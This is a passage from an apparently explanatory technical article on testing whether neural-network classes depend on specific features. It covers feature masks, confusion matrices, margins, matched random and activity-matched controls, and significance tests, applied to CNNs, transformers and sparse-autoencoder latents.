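| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The share p can be anything from 0 to 1, because "none to A" succeeds wherever A's images go.

The "all to class k" mask worked for all 16 ImageNet classes in VGG-16 and all ten digits in LeNet5. In each case, the confusion matrix was close to a solid column at k. This mask succeeded more completely than the other two, but the result shows only that an experimenter can steer the output.

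"None to class k" is more informative, and its results varied more. It worked well for most classes, but in both networks some inputs stayed in class k. The rest of the layer was still enough to classify those inputs as k, so the masked features were not necessary for them.

"All class k₁ to class k₂" also worked well on the selected pairs, which in LeNet5 included 4 and 9, 3 and 8, and 1 to 7. Its main defect was that it also moved a few inputs from other classes to k₂. The additive part of the mask may contribute to this, since it raises features that favour k₂ in the tree for every input, not only those from k₁.

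The pictures for VGG-16 often contain a faint vertical bar in column k₂, a defect that the two versions of the paper explain differently. In the longer version, Hada and colleagues attribute it to inputs from k₁ that went to some class other than k₂, and in the 2024 workshop version, to inputs from other classes that went to k₂. The workshop explanation fits the layout of the matrix. The columns are the masked network's predictions, so a bar down column k₂ means that inputs from many rows moved there. Stray inputs from k₁ would appear along row k₁.

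When masking moves inputs of class k₁ to k₂ as intended, the tree has correctly predicted both that the network would stop recognizing k₁ and which class it would output instead. But sibling classes in the tree tend to resemble each other, as 4 and 9 do, so a network that can no longer output "4" might output "9" regardless of the tree. The result would be stronger evidence for a pair that the unmasked network rarely confused.

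Hada and colleagues publish these matrices as colour plots, with blue for 0 and yellow for 1, without printing the values in the cells. A reader can see that a class has mostly moved but can't calculate how specific the effect was. Small shares are hard to see on this scale, but they can add up to many images. If each of the 14 other classes in VGG-16 sent 2% of its roughly 200 test images to k₂, about 56 images would be misplaced, more than a quarter of the number in the target row.

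The size of the masks is also uncertain. The figures given earlier, about 200 features in VGG-16 and 40 in LeNet5, come from Hada and colleagues' results. But in a passage on making the masks harder to detect, they say the masks change only about 10 to 40 features. This range fits LeNet5 but not VGG-16, and they do not explain the difference. Comparing one of these masks with a random mask of the same size would require the exact count.

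In the reverse test on VGG-16, which kept only the 1,366 features that the tree used, the confusion matrix was almost perfectly diagonal. Its rows are the original predictions, so the masked network predicted the same class as before for almost every image. If the rows were true classes, a diagonal matrix would show only that the masked network was still accurate, and two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes.

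The result doesn't show that the features the tree assigns to one class are sufficient for that class, because all the groups were kept together. It also doesn't show that these features preserve predictions better than a random 17% of the features would. Hada and colleagues suggest that much of the network is redundant, and in a redundant layer a random selection of that size might also preserve many predictions. Their control experiments don't include that comparison.

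### When no prediction changes

A mask can weaken the evidence for a class without changing a single cell of the matrix, as masking z₃ did for boats in the toy network. The lead over the strongest competitor, or margin, captures such changes. For an image of class y it is

margin = score for y − highest score for any other class.

The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) suppressed learned features of an aircraft classifier, measured the drop in margin and the share of predictions that changed, and compared both with the effect of suppressing random features.

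Margins also matter when some predictions do change. Suppose a mask lowers the margin from 8 to 3 for every image of class X, and from 2 to −1 for every image of class Y. The matrix then shows every image of Y misclassified and no change in X, even though the margin fell by 5 for X and only 3 for Y. Only the predictions for Y depend on the masked features, but the features contribute to both classes, and no more to Y than to X. An experimenter should therefore report the average change in margin for each class along with the matrix.

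In Flovik's experiments, accuracy on churches stayed stable at first as he gradually strengthened the suppression of the "church" feature, then dropped sharply. The other nine classes followed similar curves but dropped at different strengths. Someone reading a matrix made at a low strength might have concluded that none of these classes relied on its main feature.

He also calculated how much suppression would reduce each class's own score to zero, leaving out the constant term. In a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, accuracy fell to 50% well before that point. The model stops assigning an image to a class as soon as another class scores higher, so the first class's score alone is not enough to predict when this will happen.

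If g is a single linear layer, the effect of zeroing one feature on the contest between two classes is exact. Let W(p, i) be the weight of feature i in the score for class p. Zeroing the feature lowers p's lead over class l by

(W(p, i) − W(l, i)) × zᵢ.

Wong and colleagues applied this formula to each misclassified image, with the predicted class as p and the true class as l, and set the feature with the largest value to zero. In a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, this corrected 26% of the mistakes, or 5,673 images. Their main text gives a figure of over 30% for ImageNet. They used the true class to choose a separate feature for each image, so the method does not produce one mask that works for a whole test set. But the result shows that many wrong decisions have such a small lead that removing one feature reverses them.

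Normalisation can shrink all the scores, and with them every margin, in the same proportion, so a smaller margin does not always mean that a class has lost specific evidence. Experimenters who use margins should compare the proportional drop for the target class with the drop for the other classes, and treat a similar drop across all classes as a general change in scale.

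## Controls and statistics for a class-specific effect

A network can fail on one class under a mask even if that class doesn't specifically depend on the masked features. Four other explanations are common, and each has its own control.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result if the rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Removing that many features does general damage | Matched random masks | Random masks damage the class about as much |
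| The features are simply very active | Activity-matched masks | Other equally active features damage the class about as much |
| The class is easily upset | Masks chosen for other classes | The class suffers under those masks too |
| The experimenter picked the features on the test data | Separate selection and evaluation sets | The effect shrinks on the evaluation set |

### Matched random masks

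A matched random mask overwrites the same number of features in each layer as the tested mask, but chooses them at random. Some random masks do far more damage than others, so a single one is a poor reference. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, replaced the outputs of small groups of attention heads with averages in three language models. In OLMo 1B, replacing the outputs of five selected heads lowered accuracy on the name-completion task by 32 percentage points. Doing the same to one random group of five heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the contrast essentially infinite. Across ten random groups, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3, so the selected heads did about five times as much damage as the average random group.

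The comparison with random removals is weakest when removing almost anything does serious harm. On a task of continuing sequences such as days of the week, removing five selected heads from OLMo's first layer lowered the score by 81 points, but removing random groups lowered it by 57.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The drop from removing the selected heads was therefore only 1.3 standard deviations larger than the random average.

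Standard deviations can also mislead when the damage from random sets has a long-tailed distribution, as Wilam (2026) found in *Calibrated concept profiles* after zeroing sets of neurons in a language model for computer code. A likely reason for the long tail is that a few random sets include neurons that the whole model depends on. Wilam therefore counted for how many of 16 Python constructs zeroing the construct's own neurons did more damage than zeroing an average random set. At the end of the model's main training phase, the count was 14 (p = 0.002).

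### Activity-matched masks and masks for other classes

Overwriting a very active feature changes more than overwriting a quiet one. To control for this, an experimenter replaces each feature in the mask with another that is about as active but has no known link to the class. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each tested feature of a language model with five such controls on the same inputs. The tested features did more damage even in the least active quarter, where the difference was 0.27 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the tested feature always does more damage). In the most active quarter it was 0.69 to 0.83, so strong activity added to the effect but didn't explain all of it.

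A mask can seem to have a class-specific effect because the class is fragile. In this invented example, each cell shows how many of a class's 200 correct predictions become wrong under a mask.

| Mask chosen for | Piers lost | Castles lost | Barns lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| pier | 60 | 2 | 41 |
| castle | 3 | 55 | 44 |
| barn | 1 | 4 | 48 |

There is little evidence that barns depend on the features chosen for them. The barn mask reduces the number of correctly classified barns by 48 and hardly affects the other classes (bottom row), but the other two masks reduce it by nearly as much. The pier and castle masks pass this comparison between masks, although both also lower the number for barns.

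The opposite problem is a class whose accuracy can't fall much further. If the network already misclassifies nearly every image of a barn, no mask can remove many correct predictions, and the class will look unaffected. The experimenter should then measure scores or probabilities instead of accuracy.

### Separate data for choosing and testing

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) split 200 word-copying examples into two halves before measuring anything. On the first half, Huang removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn and chose the five whose removal reduced performance the most. On the second half, removing one of these five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. None of 1,000 random groups of five heads had an average drop this large.

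If k of B random groups do at least as much damage as the tested one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

Here that is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Adding 1 counts the tested group as one of the draws, so p can never be zero.

Removing the heads hurt copying, but it also hurt arithmetic. GPT-2 small got every arithmetic question wrong even before the removal, so the harm to arithmetic was visible only in the log-probabilities. The damage to copying exceeded the damage to arithmetic by 0.139, a gap that random groups often approached (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, the gap fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Huang concluded that the heads had a real effect, but that it was not reliably specific to copying.

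An experimenter can also run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan appeared to find regions related to social emotions. It warns that methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, can produce plausible results for untrained networks. In an untrained model, for example, the sets of neurons that Wilam's method selected from two separate batches of prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% by chance and 84% at the first checkpoint after training began.

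### Speech and cognitive impairment

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined most of these controls in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, a study of audio-language models, which take speech as input and answer in text. The models received recordings of older adults describing a picture of a kitchen, a standard clinical task, and had to choose whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. The researchers ran every recording twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and averaged the results to cancel any fixed preference for one option letter.

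The researchers tested eight models with four kinds of input: speech, a transcript, both together, and both with pauses and hesitations marked in the transcript. Twelve combinations of model and input, from five models, met their requirements for accuracy and number of confident correct answers. In Pitt, the main collection of recordings, they used 156 speakers to choose which neurons to mask and measured the effects on 107 others, 40 healthy and 67 with dementia.

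They chose the neurons for each combination as follows:

1. Take 15 recordings of healthy speakers and 15 of impaired speakers that the model classifies correctly in both option orders, with a lead in probability of at least 0.1 each time.
2. For every neuron in the feed-forward layers, compute the share of positions in the prompt at which it is switched on, separately for the two classes.
3. Subtract one share from the other, and assign the neuron to the class for which it is on more often.
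4. For each class, keep the neurons with the largest differences, up to 0.5% of all feed-forward neurons in the model.

A neuron that is on at 40% of positions for healthy speakers and 25% for impaired ones has a contrast of 0.15 and can enter only the "healthy" mask. The procedure produced 24 masks, with between 2,211 and 23,592 neurons each. Setting the neurons in one class's mask to zero should move answers towards the other class.

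Each mask had 20 matched random masks, drawn from neurons outside it. The researchers measured two effects: the average change in the probability of "impaired", and the average change in its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A probability near 0 or 1 has little room to move, whereas log-odds have no such limit. For each measure they computed

t = (x − ȳ)/(s√(1 + 1/K)).

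Here x is the effect of the tested mask, ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of its random masks, and K = 20 is the number of random masks. The p-value is the probability that another random mask would have an effect at least as extreme. A mask had to pass on both measures, so the test used the larger of its two p-values.

If each of the 24 masks is tested at the 5% level, about one could pass by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the masks that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/24, where i is its position in the list. The mask with that p-value and all those before it pass.

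Seven of the 24 masks passed. They came from three of the five models, and all had effects in the expected direction. The four strongest changed the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, while the average change from their random masks was at most 0.17. In the model Kimi-Audio, one "healthy" mask changed the classification to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy speakers that the model had classified correctly, compared with 16% for random masks.

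The t-test assumes that the effects of random masks follow a normal distribution, which is hard to check with only 20 of them. Ranking each mask among its random masks would avoid this assumption, but the lowest possible p-value would be 1/21, or 0.048. At that level, no mask could pass the correction unless at least 23 of the 24 beat all their random masks. As a check, the researchers still report how many masks beat all 20 of their random masks. On each measure, nine did, and chance alone would produce about one.

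Six of the eight strongest masks also passed a comparison with activity-matched sets of neurons, a harder test because the effects of these sets varied more. The Kimi-Audio mask changed the log-odds by 1.60, while the activity-matched sets averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.60. That gives t = 1.55/(0.60 × √1.05) ≈ 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.02, which is much weaker evidence than the contrast between 88% and 16% suggests. One of the two masks that failed was the "impaired" mask of Qwen3-Omni, for which most activity-matched sets had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

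The results also depended on mask size. Doubling the Kimi-Audio mask to 1% of neurons reduced its effect on the probability of "impaired" from 0.267 to 0.064, because the added neurons cancelled most of the effect of the first ones. Testing only the larger mask would therefore have hidden most of the dependence. On a second collection of recordings, four of the seven masks passed again without any new selection.

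The researchers breached the separation between selection and evaluation data once, by using the evaluation recordings to decide which models were accurate enough to study. They then checked that all twelve Pitt combinations also met the requirements on the selection recordings. The four strongest masks would still pass if the correction covered all 64 masks that the 32 combinations of model and input could have produced.

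### Why two classes need an outside reference

In a task with many classes, an experimenter can compare the damaged class with all the others. With two classes, any mask that shifts the decision boundary looks class-specific, because one class loses correct predictions and the other may gain some. For example, a mask that raised the "impaired" score equally for every speaker would seem specific to healthy speakers.

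Much of the effect that Zhao and colleagues found was a uniform shift in the models' outputs. For the four strongest masks, adding one constant to every speaker's log-odds accounted for 61% to 91% of the average squared change. The models still ranked speakers by impairment almost as well as before, so the masked neurons mainly affected where the models drew the line between healthy and impaired.

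Along with random masks, a different task serves as a control. The researchers gave the models the same recordings but asked whether the speaker was male or female. Six of the seven successful masks left these answers unchanged, and five also changed the log-odds for gender no more than random masks did. The clearest exception, the Qwen3-Omni mask that had failed the activity-matched test, changed the log-odds by 1.61, compared with 0.48 for random masks.

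The models were nearly certain about gender and much less certain about impairment, so unchanged answers alone would be weak evidence, and log-odds are a fairer comparison. The researchers also used the same method to choose masks for gender. These masks changed the log-odds for gender far more than random masks did, so the method can find neurons that affect gender decisions. Some gender masks also shifted decisions about impairment, which means the two tasks were not fully separate inside the models.

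### Random neurons also carry the information

Zhao and colleagues then trained linear probes to detect impairment from the activity of the masked neurons. On Pitt, the probes reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But probes on matched random neurons, or on all neurons, did about as well, and even a simple classifier based on the transcripts' words and word pairs reached 0.91.

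Probes using the eight neurons with the largest contrasts had an AUC 0.118 higher on average than probes using eight random neurons. With 32 neurons, the advantage shrank to 0.041, and none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Information about impairment was therefore spread widely through the network, but a much smaller group of neurons strongly affected the decision, and a good probe result would not have identified that group.

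### Small classes and paired predictions

A class with 50 test images gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057,

and the usual 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±11 percentage points. With 200 images it is ±5.5 points.

This formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the network gets all 50 images right, the interval has zero width, as if the accuracy were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the formula for small samples, partly because the interval can also extend beyond 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 93% to 100% for 50 correct answers out of 50, and from 67% to 89% for 40 out of 50. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on simulated right-or-wrong data, and the Wilson interval and the similar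 Jeffreys interval scored best.

Comparing two separate intervals also wastes information, because the masked and unmasked networks classify the same images. McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one of them is right. Suppose a mask breaks 9 correct predictions and repairs 1 wrong one, so accuracy falls from 80% to 64%. If breaking and repairing were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

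p = 2 × (1 + 10)/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

The 1 is the number of ways all ten changes could be losses, the 10 is the number of ways exactly nine could be, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.07. If the mask had instead broken 17 predictions and repaired 9, accuracy would have fallen by the same 16 points, but McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.17.

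McNemar's test shows whether the mask is likely to lower accuracy on new images of the class. It doesn't show that the masked features matter more than a random set, because a random mask may lower accuracy too. Zhao and colleagues used a paired test to compare one mask with the average of the others on each recording. When they applied it to random masks alone, 75% to 95% of the masks came out significantly different. To show that a set of features matters more than a random set, the experimenter must compare the effect of its mask with the effects of random masks, and more test images can't make up for having too few random masks.

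### Searching many features and classes

Testing each of 256 units on 365 classes makes 93,440 comparisons. Suppose no unit had any real effect, but removing any one of them changed ten predictions in every class, with losses and gains equally likely. On average, at least nine of the ten changes would be losses in 11 of every 1,024 comparisons. That is about 4 of the 365 classes for a single unit and about 1,000 comparisons over the whole search, each with a result at least as extreme as the one that gave p ≈ 0.02 above.

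One remedy is a much stricter significance threshold. Dividing 0.05 by the 93,440 tests gives about 5 in 10 million. If removing a feature corrects no wrong predictions, it must make at least 22 correct predictions wrong to meet this threshold. That is a drop of 11 percentage points in a class of 200 images, but 44 points in a class of 50. The 50-point drop that Zhou and colleagues found on waterfalls in their scene classifier meets the threshold, but many of the smaller drops they found may not.

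Measuring the drop on a second set of images removes the inflation. The experimenter finds the most damaged class for each unit on the first set, then measures the drop for that same class on the second. In the invented example, only about 11 of the 1,000 accidental results would reappear on the second set, and the average drop over the selected pairs would be close to zero. A real drop would remain.

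Random masks can also correct for the search over classes if each one goes through the same search. If the experimenter reports the tested mask's largest drop over 365 classes, it should be compared with each random mask's largest drop over those classes, rather than with the random mask's drop on the class that the tested mask damaged most. Zhou and colleagues compared single units with random mixtures of units in this way and found that single units had larger maximum drops.

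### The tree masks against these controls

Hada and colleagues' study of tree masks includes two of the four controls. They trained the tree on training images and tested the masks on every test image. The masks worked slightly better on the training images, so the test results are the more reliable measure. However, the pairs for "all class k₁ to class k₂" are selected examples, so their success rate may not hold for every pair.

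The 16 "none to class k" masks also serve as controls for one another, although the researchers don't present them that way. Each class is tested under its own mask and under the 15 masks designed for other classes. Most classes fail under their own mask but not under the others, so their failures are not simply due to being easy to disrupt.

The study reports no random masks of the same size. Its control experiments test other ways of choosing features, using the CART tree and linear models described earlier and a tree trained on mixtures of the original features. None tests a "none to class k" mask.

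A fair random mask would have to imitate both parts of the tree mask by zeroing about 200 features and adding the same small values to about 200 others. It should also draw these features from a similar number of filters. In VGG-16, 200 features drawn at random would come from about 167 of the 512 filters, while a tree mask may contain many positions from a few filters. General damage is still an unlikely explanation for the main results, since the masks zero only about 2.4% of the layer and the network still recognizes most other classes.

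Feature activity is a more serious concern. A feature with large values needs a smaller weight to have the same influence on a node, so the L1 penalty will tend to favour it unless the features are first rescaled to a common range. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing highly active features, and Hada and colleagues report no activity-matched masks that would rule this out.

The tree's random starting point made little difference to the results, but all five trees imitated the same trained network. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how different network weights would affect the features, the tree and the masks. Their study therefore leaves open whether a retrained VGG-16 would also have small groups of features on which single classes depend.

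## Applying the test to transformers and sparse autoencoder features

The basic test assumes a network with one cut, one value for each feature and a fixed list of classes. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image and audio models, don't fit these assumptions well. They compute the same features at many positions in the input, each layer adds its output to a shared running total, and the possible answers may change with every question. An experimenter therefore has to decide where to mask and what the rows of the matrix should be.

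### Where to mask

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or patches in an image, and computes a list of numbers for each token. The image model DINOv2 typically turns a photograph into 256 patches plus one token for the whole picture, so each neuron has 257 values per photograph. A mask should normally overwrite all of them, because the network may detect the same pattern at another position. This also applies to convolutional networks. When Sharma masked a learned feature of an aircraft classifier only at its most active position, the score for the true class fell by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.098 when the feature was masked at all 49 positions.

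Researchers call the list that a token carries from layer to layer the residual stream. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks read the stream and add their outputs to it:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output.

Zeroing a block's output removes only what that block adds to the residual stream. Later layers still receive everything that earlier layers added, which they can use to compensate.

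The experimenter can mask whole components (attention heads or feed-forward blocks), single neurons inside a feed-forward block, or directions in the residual stream. If the mask covers several layers, no single cut separates F from g, so the experimenter keeps every masked unit at its replacement value and lets the model recompute the rest.

### What goes into the matrix

If a model always chooses between the same answers, such as "true" and "false", those answers are the classes and an ordinary confusion matrix works. In multiple-choice questions, option A means something different in each question, so a matrix with the letters as rows would mainly show whether the mask made the model favour a particular letter.

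The experimenter can instead group the questions by task or subject, choose a mask for each group, and test every mask on every group. The resulting table has one row per mask and one column per group, like the earlier table of piers, castles and barns. Each cell shows the accuracy lost but not which wrong answers the model gave, so the experimenter should also record the share of answers that changed.

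The specificity gap summarises one column of this matrix. If d(A, B) is the accuracy that task A loses under the mask chosen for task B, then

gap(A) = d(A, A) − average of d(A, B) over all other tasks B.

In the earlier table, the gap for piers is 60 − (3 + 1)/2 = 58 lost predictions. For barns it is 48 − (41 + 44)/2 = 5.5, because barns lost many predictions under every mask.

### Whole components and single neurons

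Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used this measure on five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. For each task and model, they chose what to mask as follows:

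1. Pair each of 1,000 examples with an altered version that has a different answer.
2. For every unit, estimate how much the log-probability of the correct answer depends on the unit's change between the two versions.
3. Keep the 10% of units with the highest scores for each example.
4. Put a unit in the task's set if it appears in at least half of these 1,000 lists.
5. Zero the set and measure accuracy on 200 other examples.

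The models have up to 350,208 neurons, so running a model once for every unit would take too long. Li and Subramani instead estimated the effects in step 2 by multiplying each unit's change by the slope of the log-probability. They calculated the slope with two methods, EAP-IG, which averages it over five points between the two inputs, and RelP, which uses modified rules for passing gradients backwards through the model.

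| Average over models and tasks, except where marked | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's own units that are in the task's set (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Damage beyond a random mask, as a share of original accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap with zero (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
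| Specificity gap with the mean (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Masking the EAP-IG component sets reduced accuracy far more than random masks did, but a task lost about as much accuracy under another task's mask as under its own. An experimenter who compared the sets only with random masks would have wrongly concluded that each task had its own components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six sets shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token, whatever the task.

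Part of this overlap was unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is 24, and for most tasks nearly all 24 were feed-forward blocks, of which the model has only 26. Two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, so their masks could hardly have different effects. The random masks can't have been well matched to the task's set either, because they had to avoid that set and almost no feed-forward blocks remained outside it. The result is good evidence that sets this large, made of components this coarse, are not specific to a task, but it is weaker evidence about individual components.

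Li and Subramani also masked only the components that were in one task's set but not in another's. Masking the components specific to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, this masking reduced accuracy on the remaining tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The RelP component sets overlapped less, but most of them did little more damage than random masks, which also keeps the gap small. The average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps were 13.1 and 13.7. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1.

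Masking neurons gave much larger gaps, but masking one task's neurons also reduced accuracy on others. In Gemma 2 2B, masking a task's own neuron set removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the three multiple-choice tasks. Masking other tasks' sets removed 26% to 31%. On name completion, masking the task's own set had no effect.

The low reuse of neurons also limits the conclusions. Masking a task's set of neurons broke most of the tasks, so the decisions depended on those neurons, but the set included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered most for a typical example. The two estimates also produced different sets for the same task. On average, only 16% of the neurons in either set were in both, yet masking either set gave a similar gap, so neither can be called the only set of neurons for its task.

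### Neurons for cultures, genres and emotions

The groups in the matrix can also be subjects within one task. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) tested three models that answer questions about pictures. The questions covered local food, landmarks, clothing and similar topics from 25 cultures, defined by the country and language labels in the data. The researchers used English translations throughout so that the masks would not just select neurons for particular languages.

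They chose neurons on one half of the questions, about 5,200, and tested the masks on the other half. For each neuron and culture, they computed the share of tokens at which the neuron was active, using only questions the model had answered correctly. They then subtracted each neuron's second-highest share from its highest to get its margin. A neuron that is active at 30% of tokens for Brazil and 22% for the next-highest culture has a margin of 8 points and can enter only the Brazil set. Each mask zeroed up to 1% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks of the model's language part, at every token.

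| Model | Points lost under the culture's own mask | Points lost under other cultures' masks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Pangea-7B | 4.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In Qwen, a culture's own mask changed 12.6% of the answers, compared with 4.3% for other cultures' masks and 4.7% for a random mask. The evidence for culture-specific dependence is fairly good for Qwen and Pangea, but weak for LLaVA. It is also stronger for the average across cultures than for any one culture. With 150 test questions, a drop of 5.5 points is only about eight answers. The researchers used a single random mask for all cultures, so they couldn't measure how much the effects of random masks vary.

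Another selection method favoured neurons whose activity was concentrated on few cultures. In LLaVA, masking these neurons lowered accuracy on the chosen culture by 4.43 points, the largest drop for that model. But the off-diagonal cells show that accuracy on other cultures fell by 4.44 points, so the damage was general. In Qwen, masking the most frequently active neurons changed 17% of the answers, for the chosen culture and for others alike. Average accuracy rose by about one point, so accuracy alone would not have revealed most of these changes.

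The gaps are much smaller than those for neurons in the language models. One likely reason is that addition and science questions have less in common than questions about Brazilian and Bulgarian pictures. The masks also came from differences in activity, whereas Li and Subramani selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer.

Kawamura and colleagues adapted the same kind of activity measure to sound. Their model was a transformer trained to predict hidden parts of unlabeled recordings. It has no output for "jazz" or "anger", so they added a linear classifier for each test. The classifier is part of g, so it must stay the same in the masked and unmasked runs.

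They selected neurons by entropy. If P(c) is the share of class c's clips for which a neuron is active, and p(c) is P(c) divided by the sum over all classes, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

A neuron that is equally active for all ten musical genres has an entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.30. One that is equally active for classical music and jazz, and inactive for the rest, has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The researchers kept neurons with very low entropy, assigned them to the classes for which they were most often active, and then masked the neurons that two classes shared.

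Masking the neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both, but masking the 26 shared by classical music and jazz raised accuracy on two other genres instead. Masking shared neurons is a limited test because a neuron that responds equally to classical music and jazz can help separate both from pop but can't do much to separate them from each other. To find out what "jazz" alone depends on, an experimenter would have to mask neurons that only jazz activates and check all ten rows of the matrix. The 26 neurons were also only 0.07% of the model's total, so the model may have had plenty of other neurons for recognizing the two genres.

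### Masking one latent of a sparse autoencoder

Neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns, so masking one may remove more than the experimenter intended. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), like the one Flovik trained on a classifier's activity, offers other features to mask. In a common version, it takes the layer's list of numbers x, computes a set of latents

zₖ = max(0, wₖ·x + cₖ),

and rebuilds the list from them:

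x̂ = b + Σₖ zₖdₖ.

Each latent k has a direction dₖ, a list of numbers that is the same for every input, and zₖ is the amount of that direction in this input. Training adjusts w, c, d and b to make x̂ close to x, with a penalty that keeps most latents at or near zero for any one input. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has numbers. Sharma's SAE has 8,192 latents for a layer with 768 numbers at each position.

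The reconstruction always leaves some error, e = x − x̂. Setting zₖ to zero and passing the rebuilt list on removes both the latent's contribution and e. Suppose x is (3.0, 1.0), the SAE rebuilds it as (2.8, 1.1), and latent k contributes (2.0, 0). The rest of the network then receives (0.8, 1.1), and some of the resulting damage may come from the imperfect reconstruction.

There are two ways to avoid counting this error:

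- Subtract only the latent's contribution from the original list. This gives x − zₖdₖ = (1.0, 1.0), so e stays in place.
- Use the reconstruction in both runs, and compare (0.8, 1.1) with (2.8, 1.1) instead of with the original list.

Both methods isolate a change of (−2.0, 0). They give the same drop in the scores if g is linear but may differ otherwise because they start from different points. Sharma used the second method.

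The size of the error varies a lot. Sharma's SAE left only 0.2% of the variance in the layer unexplained. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that replacing a vision transformer's activity with its reconstruction lowered accuracy by only 0.12%. But the SAEs that Li and Subramani used for Gemma 2 2B left 6% to 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. Losing that much could make the model fail a task even when no features are masked.

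They therefore computed the error at each layer on the unmasked input and added it back in the masked run. When the mask covers many layers, the stored errors can return information that the mask removed earlier, so the test may understate dependence. Even so, masking a task's latents gave an average gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons in the same model. The latent sets were about a tenth the size of the neuron sets, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons.

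Another SAE trained on the same layer may give a different result. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs from different random starting points in each of three settings, using layers of DINOv2 and another image model, SigLIP. Li paired each sampled latent with one from another SAE, choosing the pairs so that their directions matched as closely as possible overall, and masked the two latents separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most half the size of the sampled latent's effect. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed, compared with none when Li shuffled the partners. Two latents can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image.

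Flovik found more stability at the level of a whole class. Ten SAEs learned different latents, but when the main "church" latent in each was suppressed, accuracy changed with suppression strength in nearly the same way. This test is easier to pass than Li's, because Flovik picked the strongest latent for the class separately in each SAE and compared only the predictions, while Li compared the model's entire output.

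### Why suppressing a latent disabled churches but no aircraft

Flovik and Sharma reached seemingly opposite results. Suppressing the main "church" latent disabled that class in both Flovik's ten-class ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. In Sharma's ConvNeXt-Tiny, which sorted photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy, masking any one of eight selected latents changed no predictions.

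The choice of layer is an unlikely explanation, because Flovik's SAE for ResNet-18 was placed just after the final pooling step and Sharma's just before it. Reconstruction error is also an unlikely explanation, because Sharma's SAE had very little and the comparison removed its effect.

The interventions differ much more. Flovik did not set the latent to zero. If cⱼ is entry j of the latent's direction, the method multiplies every weight from feature j in the classifier's final layer by

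aⱼ = max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|),

where α is the strength. Scaling a weight has the same effect on the scores as scaling the feature it multiplies. The edit is therefore equivalent to a partial mask, a ⊙ x, over the 512 original features of the layer. If cⱼ is 0.5, a strength of 1 halves feature j, and a strength of 2 removes it completely, including anything that other latents contribute to it. An experimenter can raise α until the class fails. Sharma's mask removes only zₖdₖ, and its size is fixed.

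Flovik also tried subtracting a multiple of the latent's direction from every image, and accuracy on churches again fell to near zero. The strength of this method is also adjustable, and it can remove more than the latent contributed.

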